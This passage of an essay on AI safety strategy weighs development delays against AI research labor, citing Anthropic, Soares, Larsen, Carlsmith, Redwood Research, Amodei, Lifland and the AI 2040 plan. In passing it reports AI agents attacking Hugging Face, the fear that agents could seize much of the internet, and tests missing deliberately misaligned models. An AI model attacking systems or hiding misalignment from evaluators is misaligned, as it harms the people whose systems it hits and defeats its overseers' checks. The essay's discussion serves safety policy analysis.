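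Anthropic has also tried a different kind of delay. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, it moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. During the delay, it moved staff to security and monitoring and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Because research continued, Lifland's modeling estimates that the delay postponed dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, a figure he thinks is slightly too low. So the company gained very little time overall but shifted a lot of labor to safety. Finding and fixing security problems is parallel work with clear criteria for success, so this case doesn't show whether a few weeks would help as much with fuzzy tasks.

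### What would change each side's advice

Soares assumes a chain about as long as the time remaining, so his project corresponds to the team with 5,000 workers and 1.9 years. But he accepts some theoretical research that might also speed up capabilities, because he thinks its contribution to alignment is much more serial than its contribution to capabilities. This is consistent with his model. If AGI is 26 years away and the chain takes 25 years, a result that brings AGI two years closer but shortens the chain to 22 years increases the spare time from one year to two.

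He should change his advice if AI agents produced a new framework for an open alignment question within months and it correctly predicted how later models behave. The 2026 proofs don't meet this condition, because mathematicians had already agreed on what to prove.

Thomas Larsen and his co-authors argued on an online forum in 2022 that more people should work on buying time instead of doing technical research, mainly because a delay helps everyone in the field at once. Under the smooth formula, with five years left, 600 researchers and λ = 0.5, one more researcher for the whole period adds as much progress as a delay of a day and a half. With 225,000 researchers, one more adds as much as a delay of six minutes. On this view, delay becomes more valuable as labor grows.

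But the argument is about progress, which matters less once success is likely. Larsen and his co-authors should give different advice if alignment turned out to be easy enough for the expected AI labor to solve anyway. A finding that developers usually make up the lost time after a delay would also weaken their case, since the field would then gain less time than the delay lasted.

Carlsmith describes the problem as a race between a capabilities feedback loop, in which AI helps build more capable AI, and a safety feedback loop, in which AI improves the methods that keep AI safe. He wants the safety loop either to stay ahead of the capabilities loop or to hold it back, so labor and delay are two ways to reach the same goal. His whole plan depends on whether people can evaluate the research. If they can't, the effective labor L is very small however many agents are running, and a delay would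 give them more papers they can't rely on.

The experiments he proposes would therefore be the most useful evidence about his advice. If people using AI learned to spot planted errors in conceptual arguments much more reliably, he would have reason to rely more on AI labor and ask for less delay. If they did not, time would be useful mainly for human research or for finding another kind of labor, such as the whole-brain emulation he mentions, a computer copy of a human brain. He also mentions the option of never building superintelligence.

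Redwood Research's work on deferring to AI, led by Ryan Greenblatt, assumes that companies may have to hand over safety research and strategy to AI because people will be unable to keep up. It recommends handing over at about the lowest level of capability at which AI can do the job, since more capable systems are harder to check. AI labor then replaces the years that people would have needed, and the remaining delay is used to make sure that these systems can be trusted. Redwood's researchers should ask for a longer delay if tests continue to miss deliberately misaligned models, as standard evaluations recently did, or if agents that do well on short tasks prove unreliable on long, fuzzy ones.

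Amodei's request for "an extra year or two" in September 2026 rests on the more specific assumption that this much time near the present level of AI is enough to greatly reduce the risk. He said he wanted it now because AI progress had sped up sharply since the summer, mostly through AI helping to build AI, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take control of much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An extra year or two would at least double that period. The Indian Express reports that he would also use the time to improve the companies' "operational excellence", meaning how carefully they run their systems.

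Amodei and Lifland, who wants many years of slowdown, agree that delay and AI labor both help. In terms of the smooth formula, they disagree mostly about c. Reducing the chance of failure tenfold takes 2.3c of progress. If Amodei has a tenfold reduction in mind, he must think the industry can make about that much progress in one or two years. If Lifland thinks it takes ten years, he expects progress, relative to the difficulty, to be five to ten times slower.

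Lifland and Amodei also draw different political conclusions from their estimates. Lifland thinks a slowdown of many years probably needs an international agreement, because America's lead over China is much shorter than that. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, but he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI can't be built safely. Amodei should move toward Lifland's view if alignment teams fixed the known failures during a year of slower progress and the next models still developed serious new ones. Lifland should move toward Amodei's if several generations in a row had only minor failures and developers also had better ways to find hidden ones.

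The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, also called Plan A, has the longest delay of these proposals. It is a detailed scenario of what Larsen, Lifland, Greenblatt and their coauthors think should happen, not a prediction. The American and Chinese governments agree to slow AI down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Larsen aims to spread development over about a decade instead of a single year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The delay does not simply replace AI labor, because the scenario almost entirely pauses further gains in ability around 2035, when AI matches the best human experts at almost every task. Researchers then have about five years to use the best AI labor that the agreement allows.

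80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a plan whose principles include banning the rapid growth in capabilities that automated research could cause and having the largest training centers publish what they do, including their alignment methods. Publication would mean fewer teams repeat one another's work, which is equivalent to raising λ, so the plan would make the extra labor more productive as well as giving it more time. In an interview described by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, describes the decade before 2040 as the time to solve alignment.

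Plan A makes sense if alignment is very hard, if removing the last part of the risk is worth years of delay, and if the two governments can check that each is keeping the agreement. A reader who commented on its announcement thought it wrongly assumed that political leaders would see AI the way the safety community does by 2028, and that it neglected the possibility of the American government taking over the AI companies. The project already has other advice in case verification proves impossible. Lifland says that if China seemed determined to race whatever happened, America should continue as slowly as it could without losing.

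A technical finding could also shorten the plan. If agents solved fuzzy alignment problems in months, and their solutions held up on two or three generations of more capable models, the second five years would add little safety and would still postpone the medical benefits. Researchers could test this during the slowdown by measuring how much alignment progress each month of AI labor produces before 2035.
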